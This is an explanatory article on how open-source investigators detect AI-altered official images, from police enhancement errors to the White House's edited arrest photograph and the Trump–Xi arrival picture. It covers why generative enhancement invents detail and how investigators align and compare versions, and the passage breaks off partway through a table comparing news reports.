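# Open-source investigation as a check on AI-altered official images

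## Official images and the people who check them

An official image is a photograph, video or satellite picture that a public body publishes as a record of something that happened. Police forces publish pictures of suspects and seized drugs, defence ministries publish satellite pictures, and governments publish photographs of meetings and arrests. Some of these bodies now edit their images with generative AI, software that can produce new picture content on request, and they often don't disclose it. Open-source investigators try to detect these edits using material that anyone can in principle obtain, such as posted videos, satellite pictures and public records. They call this work verification, which means checking whether an image shows the place, time and event that its publisher claims, and whether someone has altered it.

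In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest, but the same photograph on the Homeland Security secretary's account showed her with a neutral expression (Brook and Raza, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, 2026). The White House also posts cartoonish AI pictures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which are not official images because they aren't presented as records of real events. Publishers can dispute which kind a picture is. A White House official answered criticism of the arrest photograph by saying "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The sensible test is how the publisher presented the picture at the time. By that test the arrest photograph is an official image, because it was realistic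 and its caption announced an arrest.

### Why official images carry weight

Public bodies have access that others lack. On a closed-off street, or over a target hundreds of miles away, an institution may have the only camera, so its picture becomes the record by default. Fact-checkers also use official pictures to check other images. When a photograph circulated in November 2026 in which a Chinese official towered over Vladimir Putin, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Huge Height Difference Between Vladimir Putin And Chinese Official* (2026) exposed it by pointing to the original that the Kremlin had published.

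News agencies distribute official pictures to their customers, so an altered picture can circulate under an agency's name. Years before generative AI, the Associated Press stopped using US military photographs for a week because one had been altered. It lifted the ban after the Pentagon promised to avoid distributing altered images, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The agency also told its staff that at least two editors must examine any outside image closely in Photoshop and drop it if they doubted its integrity.

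Readers may be inclined to believe images whatever their source. Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, cites a Reuters Institute study in which many news consumers trusted visual media more than text. The study concerned pictures in general, and it is only a guess that an official source increases that trust.

### The range of processing

Hardly any image reaches the public exactly as the camera stored it. The changes range from cropping to inventing content, and are most usefully ordered by how much they add to what the camera recorded.

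Cropping adds nothing to an image, but it can remove a bystander or a weapon near the edge. Compression makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail, and social media platforms apply it to much of what users upload. Malachy Browne of the New York Times' Visual Investigations team says in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that copies of videos often have changed frame rates, so an analyst without the original footage can miss a detonation. Redaction covers or blurs part of the picture, usually a face or a number plate. Brightness correction lightens or darkens the whole image or selected areas (known as dodging and burning), which can make a detail visible or hide it in shadow.

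Newsrooms accept most of these changes within limits. The Associated Press code, quoted in Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, allows cropping, dodging and burning, conversion to greyscale and normal toning, but forbids adding or removing elements. It also forbids obscuring a face, so a redaction that police make for good legal reasons would break the rule if an AP photographer made it. World Press Photo's *Integrity of the Image* (2014), a study of practice at media organisations, found a near-global consensus on the line between adjustment and manipulation. In 2024 several agencies enforced their limits by withdrawing a family photograph issued by the British royal household. The Conversation stressed that the withdrawal showed only that the editing exceeded those limits, not that the picture was AI-generated or fake.

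AI enhancement means using a generative model to sharpen, enlarge or clean an image. The model cannot recover detail that the camera missed, so it adds plausible detail instead. In September 2026 police in Auckland posted a photograph of a bass guitar recovered three years after its theft, and described it as a Fender worth $4,299. Readers saw the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and mocked the valuation. The store manager in the photograph told the broadcaster RNZ that the instrument was a Fender. Police had told him that it looked "too blurry" in the original shot and that they had used AI to improve it, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). The tool had put a Squier logo on the headstock. Police also enhance faces, where such errors matter more. In a test image from a security camera, NIST (2026), the US standards institute,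 found that generative processing had added detail and colour around the eyes and mouth that were not in the input. Also in September 2026, a North Carolina sheriff took down an AI-altered picture that his office had posted to help identify people connected to a break-in, and ended the practice, as Weston reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026).

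Generative editing of part of an image goes further, because a person asks the software to change something. The result is a hybrid image, a real photograph in which AI-generated content has replaced a small area. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators and builds verification tools, told Columbia Journalism Review that hybrids are the hardest fakes to spot. He gave the example of an authentic photograph of an atrocity in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The weeping version of the arrest photograph is a hybrid. Full fabrication, at the end of the range, involves no camera and no real scene, although the publisher may still attach a real place and date to the image.

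The steps overlap. The Auckland bass ended up with the same false logo that a forger would have added on purpose. Labels do little to separate the steps, because "made with AI" fits a light clean-up and a complete invention equally well. Vancouver police put that label on a photograph of seized drugs and cash in June 2026, then deleted and replaced the image after a backlash, as Steacy reported in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash* (2026).

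### Original files and processing histories

Forensic examiners, who prepare images for court, judge changes to images by a different standard than newsrooms do. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, accepts any change if the examiner preserves the original, works on a copy, and documents the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to understand them. Sharpening of any degree can therefore be acceptable, but only if the examiner documents it.

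The first condition concerns the original file, as the camera or recording system first wrote it, before any export, edit or upload. The second concerns the processing history, a list of everything done to the image between capture and publication. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Management* (2024), a proposed US standard, indicates how detailed that list should be. Under the guide, examiners who use advanced techniques record the techniques, software version, settings and parameters. The guide defines originals more loosely. A laboratory is to treat an image from an outside source as original from the moment it receives it, so a police laboratory may properly call a security-camera clip "original" even if somebody exported and compressed it before it arrived. An outsider who asks for the original file should therefore ask which copy the institution means.

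Members of the public who look at an official image on social media usually have only the published copy, the institution's word, and whatever other people recorded, without the original file or its history.

### Where open-source investigators come from

The practice took shape around the 2011 Arab uprisings. Storyful, a Dublin company founded in 2010, watched social media for newsworthy events and checked the footage before newsrooms used it. Browne worked there before he joined the New York Times. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he recalled the flood of video from Libya, Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen and Syria, which traditional newsrooms had no established way to verify. The Syrian civil war then made reporting on the ground too dangerous for many journalists, and remote methods partly replaced it. Several independent groups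 developed these methods: the research agency Forensic Architecture, founded in 2010; SITU Research, a visual investigations practice; Airwars, which documents war from open sources; and the Syrian Archive, which collects and preserves footage.

Bellingcat followed in 2014. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, had been using online videos to document weapons in the Syrian war. The group's first major investigation concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, shot down over eastern Ukraine that July. Higgins and other volunteers studied footage posted online and found support for the claim that pro-Russian fighters had launched a Buk missile from occupied land that day. They also challenged satellite pictures that Russia's defence ministry had shown at a press conference, which Nieman Reports describes as apparently doctored. So outsiders were checking official images for alteration well before generative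 AI made alteration easy.

The Times, the Washington Post, the BBC, the Financial Times and others have since set up their own teams. In 2020 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a common standard written with courts and official inquiries in mind. It defines open source information as anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes material obtained through a freedom-of-information request, but not a conversation with a witness. Few checks on official images rely on open source information alone. In Auckland the sceptical readers worked only from the picture, but it took a reporter's questions to learn what the police had done. Even skilled use of these methods has limits, and newsrooms examining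 the same videos of the 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital reached different conclusions. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told Columbia Journalism Review that footage from Gaza and Iran is much scarcer than it was from Syria and Ukraine, which leaves less to compare any single image with.

### Four separate questions

People discussing an official image often confuse four questions: whether someone altered the file, whether the image misstates the event, who altered it and with what tool, and whether that person meant to deceive. These questions are worth separating because each needs its own evidence, but even careful definitions combine them. World Press Photo describes manipulation as a material change, made by adding or removing content, that is designed to mislead. The Auckland photograph has added content, but no one has shown that it was designed to mislead, so it fits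 neither manipulation nor harmless adjustment.

Investigators look for evidence of alteration in the image file or by comparing it with another. They check for traces of repeated compression and examine the metadata, which is information stored with the picture, such as the device, date and editing software, though OHCHR notes that uploading often strips it. They may also run a detector, software that estimates from pixel statistics whether someone made or edited an image with AI, or look for a watermark, an invisible signal that an AI tool places in its output so that software can recognise it later. The original file is the best evidence because comparing the image with it shows every difference.

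An image can misrepresent an event even if the file shows no sign of alteration. BBC journalists found, for example, that channels purporting to show Ukrainians selling NATO weapons used years-old photographs that had appeared on a gun enthusiast's website in 2014. To check an image against the event, investigators can use a reference image (an independent picture of the same scene), witnesses, weather records, maps and shadows. Geolocation means working out where an image was taken from what it shows, and chronolocation means working out when.

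A picture altered with AI can also still show a real event. In November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a snapshot of himself and his father watching football, and people noticed an AI watermark in it. He replied that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the picture, and posted a version with only those photographs blocked out. Fact-checkers found the watermark in the first picture and none in the second, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026).

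A watermark can also help to identify the tool, if the check for it is reliable. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's check at first flagged the White House arrest photograph as a product of Google's own AI tools and later gave different answers. Even a consistent result points only to a company's software and doesn't show who edited the image, which might have been a press officer, a contractor or whoever supplied the picture. Content Credentials are signed records of an image's origin and edits, attached to the file under an industry standard called C2PA. They could supply much of the missing history if the publisher attaches them and they survive the upload. Otherwise, that information tends to come from the institution itself.

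Pixel analysis cannot reveal intent, which has to be judged from what the publisher knew, whether it had an unaltered version available, what its own rules required and how it explained itself. The false Squier logo undermined the police's own caption, which is a fair reason to believe that nobody in Auckland wanted it there, even though the edit broke the force's AI policy. Taking a picture down after complaints is much weaker evidence, because a publisher might do that whether it had made an embarrassing mistake or been caught deceiving people.

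Investigators make a false positive when they call an unaltered image altered, and a false negative when they call an altered image unaltered. With any given method, requiring stronger signs of alteration reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The counts also depend on what "altered" means, since almost every published picture would qualify if cropping and compression did. A false negative leaves a misleading image in the record with an outsider's endorsement. A false positive wrongs an institution that published an honest picture, and it adds to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake because fakes are common. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at the Washington Post, told Columbia Journalism Review that she worries less about proving that something is synthetic than about proving to people that something is real.

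## How AI enhancement changes what a photograph shows

Counting pixels shows how much detail a model must add when it enhances a picture.

### What a small picture leaves out

A square patch of a sharp greyscale photograph, 128 pixels on each side, holds 16,384 brightness values. Shrinking it by a factor of 8 in each direction, by replacing every 8×8 block with its average, leaves a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that holds 256 values. Something similar happens when the same object is eight times further from the camera, because each pixel then collects light from a much larger part of it. Restoring the full-size patch means supplying the other 16,128 values, which are 98.4% of the total.

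Each surviving value gives only the average of its block. A block of 64 pixels that averages to mid-grey may have been evenly grey, or half black and half white, and 32 black and 32 white pixels can be arranged in about 1.8 billion billion ways. Most of those arrangements look like static and would never appear in a photograph, but some look like the stroke of a letter, and others like the same stroke moved a little or turned on its side. If a letter covers only one or two blocks, different letters can produce the same averages.

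Ordinary interpolation calculates the missing pixels with a formula. If two neighbouring values are 40 and 120, linear interpolation gives the seven new pixels between them the values 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 110. Bicubic interpolation, a common choice in photo software, fits a smooth curve through the nearest 16 values. Both methods use only the picture itself and give the same result every time, so anyone who has the input can repeat the process. The enlarged picture stays blurry, so a viewer can see how little the camera recorded. A traditional sharpening filter raises the contrast where brightness already changes. It can leave halos around edges, but it doesn't invent text.

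### How a generative model fills the gap

Developers train an enhancement model by shrinking, blurring and compressing sharp photographs, then adjusting the model until it turns the damaged copies back into something close to the originals. The model learns which fine detail usually goes with which coarse pattern, and it applies those associations to any new picture.

One line of probability theory shows why the result is a guess. Let x be a sharp picture and y the small one. Then

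p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The left side is the probability that x is the true scene, given y. On the right, p(y | x) is the probability that x shrinks to y, and p(x) is how common pictures like x are, which the model estimates from its training data of other people's photographs. If shrinking is plain averaging, p(y | x) has the same value for every picture whose blocks average correctly and is zero for the rest. The camera's 256 values rule out a great many pictures, but only p(x) ranks those that remain. Relying on p(x) hardly matters for grass or brickwork, since nobody relies on the position of one blade of grass, but the fine detail of a logo, a hand or a face is usually what people want to see.

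The sharpness of an enhanced image does not indicate its accuracy. A model trained only to keep its average error small tends to produce a blurry blend of all the plausible pictures, while a generative model produces one plausible picture. A diffusion model, now a common type of generative model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the blurry photograph. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, and each picture is sharp.

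Real photographs also suffer damage that the training pairs did not include. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) cites this mismatch as the cause of the obviously twisted features that GFP-GAN, a face-restoration model, produces from badly degraded pictures.

Researchers call invented detail "hallucination", but they define it in different ways. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts detail as hallucinated if it could not plausibly have been present in the small input image. Detail that merely differs from the true scene counts only to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as out of place. This definition suits attractive enlargements better than official images, because a wrong logo of the right size in the right place would hardly count. *VHA* (2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs. It uses an AI model to write one set of questions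 about the enhanced picture and another about the true one, puts both sets to each picture, and scores the disagreements between the answers. But it needs the true sharp picture, which outsiders rarely have.

When asked for a small edit, a chatbot's image tool commonly regenerates the whole image, so a request to change one corner can also alter objects elsewhere.

### Pictures of seized and recovered goods

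The Auckland bass is a simple example of the lettering problem. On 16 September 2026, police posted the photograph on the Facebook page for North Shore, Rodney and West Auckland. It showed an officer and three music shop workers holding the instrument. Commenters who believed the false Squier logo valued the bass at about $600. Police deleted the post after RNZ sent questions. In a statement reported by RNZ and relayed by News Wire, police called the photograph "genuine" and said that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus".

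The photograph began as a real one. But a maker's name on a headstock takes up few pixels in a group picture, and Squier basses closely resemble Fenders, so the software could plausibly have filled in either name. The evidence that the instrument is a Fender comes from outside the picture, from the shop manager's account and an online listing whose serial number matched the stolen bass. RNZ asked for the unaltered image and asked how much the software had changed it. By 18 September police had not named the tool or said whether staff had altered other posts in the same way. Their policy tells staff to label AI output and name the tool unless there is an operational reason not to.

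Vancouver police posted a picture of seized drugs and cash on 24 June 2026, after nine arrests around a transit station. Commenters pointed out that $50 bills appeared to carry the number 20, and one asked whether police were "faking evidence now". Sergeant Adam Donalson told CTV News that the force had used software to remove the names of the accused. According to Steacy, the picture carried a "made with AI" label on X but not on Facebook. The department did not answer a question about whether it had an AI policy. It replaced the picture with the original photograph, cropped to leave out the names, which would have protected the accused from the start.

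Earlier cases were similar. In mid-2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The tool also altered the packaging. The department's apology, reproduced in Police Magazine's *Maine agency apologizes for using AI to edit evidence photo*, said, "None of us caught it or realized it." Police1, a news site for law enforcement, reported that a sheriff's office in Arkansas used a tool to tidy the room behind a display of drugs and cash. The edit removed debris from the top of a file cabinet and also changed some of the evidence on the table.

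In each of these cases, members of the public noticed the fault after the force had published the picture. Staff who edit an image probably look for the change they asked for and have little reason to recheck the banknotes. But these cases came to light because the errors were obvious or the subject attracted experts such as bass players, so they cannot be used to estimate how often subtler changes go unnoticed.

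### How well enlargers restore lettering

Researchers test how well enlargement preserves text by running text-recognition software on the enlarged pictures. In *TextSR* (2025), several methods enlarged photographs containing text to two and four times their size. Plain bicubic interpolation was hard to beat for legibility, and two diffusion models, StableSR and SUPIR, produced wrong characters or textures that were not text. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) scored methods on both appearance and text recognition, using three collections of street lettering, and found that many improved the appearance but made the text harder for the software to read.

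*TEXTS-Diff* (2026) reports that three established enlargers reached recognition accuracies between 0.37 and 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, on one set of real photographs of text. The recognition software caused some of the errors, and the photographs were difficult, so these figures are not an error rate for police pictures. All three papers also introduce new methods, which creates an incentive to choose tests on which older methods do badly. The strong results for bicubic interpolation are more convincing, because reporting them does little to promote a generative method.

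*TGSR* (2026) attributes the wrong characters to the way most enlargers refine every region alike, even where the signal is too ambiguous to determine which letter was there. Its method first predicts where it can recover the characters, enlarges the text only there, and leaves the rest as it was. Such a tool would suit official images much better, since it might have left the Auckland headstock blurry.

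Brand names caused a similar dispute after the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted a photograph of a woman's shoes and bag at the election-night event of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, and listed the designer labels she had seen there. Vanity Fair noticed details on the bag and shoes that the real designs lack. According to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*, Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the picture, that the woman really was wearing Valentino shoes and carrying a Chanel bag, and that "The observation holds". She may well be right, because she was in the room, but readers have to take her word for it. AI models fill in the kind of detail that distinguishes one brand from another, and in the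 Auckland case the model filled in the wrong brand.

### The enhanced still of the Pretti shooting

Members of the public make the same mistake with pictures of what public bodies do. On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. A bystander's video shows the moment as a dark blur, 1 minute and 3 seconds in. By the next day, an AI-enhanced version of that frame was on X, and it looked like a press photograph of an agent holding a gun to Pretti's head.

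Sarah Thompson of the fact-checking site Lead Stories compared the enhanced picture with the video it came from. Many copies of the video had already been brightened or sharpened, so she looked for one that appeared untouched and laid the picture over the matching frame. Her article, *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, reports that the kneeling agent was missing his head and both hands in the enhanced version. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding band, appeared where his head should have been. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) adds that a leg had merged into a gun on the ground, and that a boot in the corner had become something like a rock or a block of ice.

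The picture was hard to discuss because its general shapes matched the video. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*, 2026) that the image combined something real with invented elements. Because the shooting had happened and the pose was roughly right, a person who called the picture fake could seem to be siding with the agents.

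The invented detail was directly relevant to the main dispute. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reportedly said that Pretti had been "brandishing" a gun, while local authorities said that agents had already taken it from him. Some people who saw the enhanced image thought it showed a gun in his hand. A frame-by-frame comparison of the original videos established that an agent in a grey coat had disarmed him by that moment.

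Other users ran the blurry footage through AI tools to see whether the gun in it matched the confiscated weapon in a photograph the department had released. The tools produced sharp pictures of a gun that did not look like the one in the photograph, Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat says in CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings*. The comparison was worthless because one of the images came from an AI model, but a careless investigator could have taken the mismatch as proof that the official image was false. Anyone who checks an official image must therefore also find out whether somebody has enhanced the reference image.

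### Faces

Errors in a face can point to the wrong person. Drew Robinson, the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, had hoped the AI-altered picture he later withdrew would help identify people connected to a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway, Weston reported on 16 September 2026. Police in League City, Texas, used a design platform with AI features to clear up a blurry booking photograph of a woman accused of organised retail theft, then sent it out in a press release. They told reporters that they had not intended to change her appearance and had no formal AI policy yet, according to Police1.

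When police ask the public to recognise a face, a feature invented by AI can make the picture resemble a stranger or stop people who know the real suspect from recognising it. NIST gives one example of the second effect with face-recognition software. A search with an unedited security-camera image returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After generative processing of the image, that person no longer appeared among the candidates. NIST also warns of the opposite error, in which an enhanced face matches an innocent person with a high score.

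The most damaging case began on 7 January 2026, when a masked immigration agent in Minneapolis shot Renee Good in her car. Users on X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to remove the mask from frames of a bystander's video, and it returned an image of a bare face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes other versions made from the same footage, one with the man smiling and another with both his hands on his phone.

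The picture spread with the name Steve Grove attached. One man of that name was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". Another, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota, and told a local paper he had 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. News organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, whose face did not match the AI picture. MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reported that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. The picture may not have started the rumour, but a sharp face that happened to resemble the Missouri man would have helped it spread.

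Two months later, Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, measured how closely such pictures match the real face. They removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them. Grok completed 80. They also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 US senators. Recognition software then scored each result's similarity to a true photograph on a scale from −1 to 1.

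| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Half face completed by Gemini, and the original | 0.52 |
| Half face completed by Grok, and the original | 0.51 |
| Half face completed by ChatGPT, and the original | 0.34 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, and official portrait | 0.41 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, and official portrait | 0.37 |
| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

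The AI faces' similarity scores fell between those for the same person and those for strangers, roughly as expected when the eyes are real and the AI has guessed the mouth. Cooper and Farid then set the software as an agency might, by choosing how often it could wrongly match two strangers. When they allowed one wrong match in 100, it failed to match 8.1% of the unmasked senators with their own portraits. At one in a million, it failed for 52.3%, compared with 0.0049% for pairs of ordinary photographs.

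If its false-match rate held in a search of a million strangers, the setting that gave the 8.1% figure would return about 10,000 wrong people. The strict setting would return about one, but would miss the right person half the time. The results may be better for senators than for other people, since Cooper and Farid note that models may have seen public figures in training. They also had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the similarity to the senator's real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, so any one such picture is a single guess from a wide range.

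Better models may narrow that spread, but Cooper and Farid consider the difficulty inherent, because no model can recover what a mask hides. More recent tools still have trouble with visible faces. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), from Phota Labs Research, found that a subject's identity can drift during editing and restoration. Its comparison included GPT-Image-2, the successor to the ChatGPT image model in the unmasking test. Phota sells a remedy, so it benefits if the problem appears serious.

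However, *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points. The researchers degraded web photographs and compared each one with a good picture of the same person. Enhancement may well help software choose among known candidates when the damage is of a familiar kind, but that does not make the enhanced face a reliable portrait of someone unknown. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that AI restoration helped only under some conditions, and that a better-looking face did not guarantee a better match. The paper warns agencies against applying such tools to every image and, like OSAC's guide, recommends documenting the processing.

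A sounder way to improve a face is to combine several low-resolution pictures of the same person, as *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) both do. If the person moves slightly between frames, each frame samples the face a little differently. Eight frames of the 16×16 patch would give up to 2,048 measurements instead of 256, but the full patch needs 16,384, so the model still fills in the rest. Police who hold the camera footage have those frames, while the public usually sees one still.

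NIST's rule is that examiners who use generative tools anyway must judge any possible match against the unedited image. The public cannot do this when a force publishes only the enhanced picture.

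## Comparing an official image with other pictures of the same scene

Outsiders who cannot get the unedited image can sometimes find another picture of the same scene and compare it with the official one. The method needs little special equipment, and readers can check the result by eye.

### Collecting and dating every version

An institution may post one picture on several accounts, and other users copy it within minutes. Investigators save as many versions as they can, because publishers delete pictures that attract criticism, as the Auckland and Vancouver police did. They also record when each version appeared. A timestamp shows that a picture existed by then, but not when it was made, and an edited copy can reach the public before the original photograph.

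Investigators then search for earlier copies by uploading the picture to a reverse image search service such as Google Images, TinEye or Yandex, which returns similar pictures from around the web. The results can include an unaltered version. On 4 September 2025 the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a picture of Donald Trump with a bloated face, without comment. Schenk (2025), in *Edited Photo Of Trump With Bloated Face*, compared it with its source, an Associated Press photograph from a 2022 golf tournament, and showed that someone had enlarged the chin and neck.

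The source may also be a frame of video, which is harder to find with a search for still pictures. On 5 July 2026 Trump posted an image of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, gazing at him. Lead Stories' *'Restraining Order' Image of Meloni Gazing at Trump is EDITED* (2026) traced it to genuine video of her sharing a joke with Trump and other leaders at a G7 summit the month before.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a match. When the US senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of himself on 12 July 2026, social media users claimed that it dated from his 2023 hospital stay or was AI-generated. PolitiFact (2026) found no copy online from before the release, and forensics experts saw no signs of generative AI, so PolitiFact rated the claims false. The failed search made reuse unlikely but did not rule it out, because an old photograph could have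 gone unpublished for three years. One expert advised anyone with doubts to look for other photos.

### Aligning two versions

Suppose that two versions look alike except in one place. The investigator picks fixed points that appear in both, such as the corner of a window or a badge on a uniform, and then moves and resizes one picture until those points coincide. If one version is a cropped and resized copy of the other, a point at (x, y) in the first lies in the second at

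x′ = s·x + a,  y′ = s·y + b

where s is the change in size, and a and b are the sideways and vertical shifts. Two fixed points are enough to work out all three numbers. If points at (400, 300) and (1200, 300) in the first picture lie at (100, 50) and (500, 50) in the second, then s is 0.5, and a and b are both −100. The formula now predicts where everything else should be. A shirt button at (800, 900) should lie at (300, 350), and the investigator can test as many such predictions as the picture has details.

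Once the two pictures are aligned, software can subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel. Where they agree, the result is close to zero, though rarely exactly zero, because each upload may compress the file differently. An edited region stands out as a bright patch. Switching quickly between the aligned pictures also works, because the viewer notices whatever changes.

Two separate photographs of people hardly ever align this well, partly because the camera moves. When a camera shifts sideways by a distance d, an object at distance Z moves in the picture by about f·d/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, around 3,000 for a typical phone. If the phone moves 5 centimetres, a person 3 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall 10 metres away shifts by 15. Once the investigator has lined up the wall, the person is still 35 pixels out of place, and resizing cannot align both.

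People in the scene also move between pictures. Someone walking across the frame at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is 140 pixels at a distance of 3 metres. Neighbouring frames of a rapid burst therefore differ even when a tripod keeps the background in place.

If the folds in the clothing, the hands and the people in the background all match to within a pixel or so, but one face does not, both versions come from a single exposure. Someone made one from the other, or made both from a third file. Investigators need further evidence to tell which of these happened and which version is real.

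A chatbot's image tool often redraws the whole picture, so subtracting one image from the other can show small differences everywhere. The large shapes may still line up, but the subtraction no longer isolates a single edited region.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 18 January 2026 Levy Armstrong helped lead a demonstration during a Sunday service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a local immigration officer is apparently a pastor. On the morning of Thursday 22 January, Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong's arrest on X, showing her handcuffed, with a calm face. About 30 minutes later the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, captioned "ARRESTED" and calling Levy Armstrong a far-left agitator. In this version her mouth is open, her forehead is wrinkled and tears run down her face, according to AFP's *White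 House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone also appeared to have darkened her face.

The post did not disclose the edit. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reported that Vice President JD Vance reposted the weeping version. The image had about 2.5 million views by that afternoon. The protester's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the picture could prejudice potential jurors.

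Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at Berkeley, overlaid the two images and concluded that the White House version was manipulated, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. The overlay was strong evidence because a single exposure cannot show both faces, so one of the pictures had to be false even if Levy Armstrong had cried at some other point that day.

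The overlay alone could not show which image had been altered. Noem's version appeared half an hour before the White House's, but that proves little about which file is older, and her department belongs to the same administration. The better evidence came from people outside the government. Levy Armstrong's husband, Marques Armstrong, told supporters at the St Paul courthouse that she had stood tall and walked without crying, and said, "We have the videos to prove that". He is not a neutral witness, but The Philadelphia Inquirer also described photographs and video of the arrest in which she looked mostly impassive.

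The White House never offered a competing account of her expression. It answered reporters' requests for comment with a link to the X post about memes by Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director. AFP read this as a tacit acknowledgement that someone had modified the image. A spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, mocked people who asked whether it was digitally altered. Five days later, Huamani (2026) reported in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* that officials were still standing by the post. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told her that officials presumably called the picture a meme to shield themselves from criticism.

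The comparison showed that the White House had published an altered picture, but it did not identify the editing tool. Farid told CBS News that the edit was probably made with AI, AFP said it was unclear whether the editor had used an AI tool or ordinary software, and Google's watermark check gave inconsistent results.

### The Trump–Xi arrival photograph

Chinese President Xi Jinping landed at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on 23 September 2026, and Trump met him on the tarmac. The next morning Trump posted a picture of the two men on his social network, Truth Social, under the words "Only Trump". In the picture, Trump salutes as a bomber flies overhead.

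*Trump delte manipuleret billede* (Madsen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., compared the picture Trump posted with a photograph by Brendan Smialowski of the news agency AFP. Trump grimaces as the B-1 bomber passes in the original pictures, but stands upright and salutes in the version he posted. He wore gloves at the ceremony, but one seems to be missing in the posted picture. The aircraft, Xi's appearance and parts of the background also differ. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) reported that experts assumed AI was involved. *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), a fact-check for the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE, concluded that someone had manipulated the picture with AI.

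This comparison did not depend on finding the exact file that the editor had started from, because several press photographers had independently recorded what the arrival looked like. Madsen used an AFP photograph, Artuch's article credits the Associated Press, and Raw Story's *'Where's Melania?' Trump pic raises eyebrows* (2026) described a Reuters photograph as the original.

A separate exposure shows a slightly different moment, so a picture of Trump grimacing cannot by itself rule out a salute a second later. The investigator has to look for differences that could not arise in a second. A person's facial features and clothes don't change that quickly, so the woman standing behind Trump was the most useful detail in the picture.

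News outlets disagreed about who she was, and also about the two first ladies. On 25 September, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* suggested that she was Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump who reportedly helps with his social media. The same day, IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Weird' AI-Style Photo Edits Out Melania* (2026) identified her as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol.

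| Report | Woman behind Trump | First ladies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Story, 24 September | Crowley, apparently with Harp's face over hers | Critics noticed that Melania Trump was absent, but one user said both wives were hidden behind their husbands |
| The Jerusalem Post, 25 September | Apparently Harp | Digitally erased in one passage, "either cropped out or obscured" in another |
| IBTimes UK, 25 September | Crowley, with her appearance changed | Removed |
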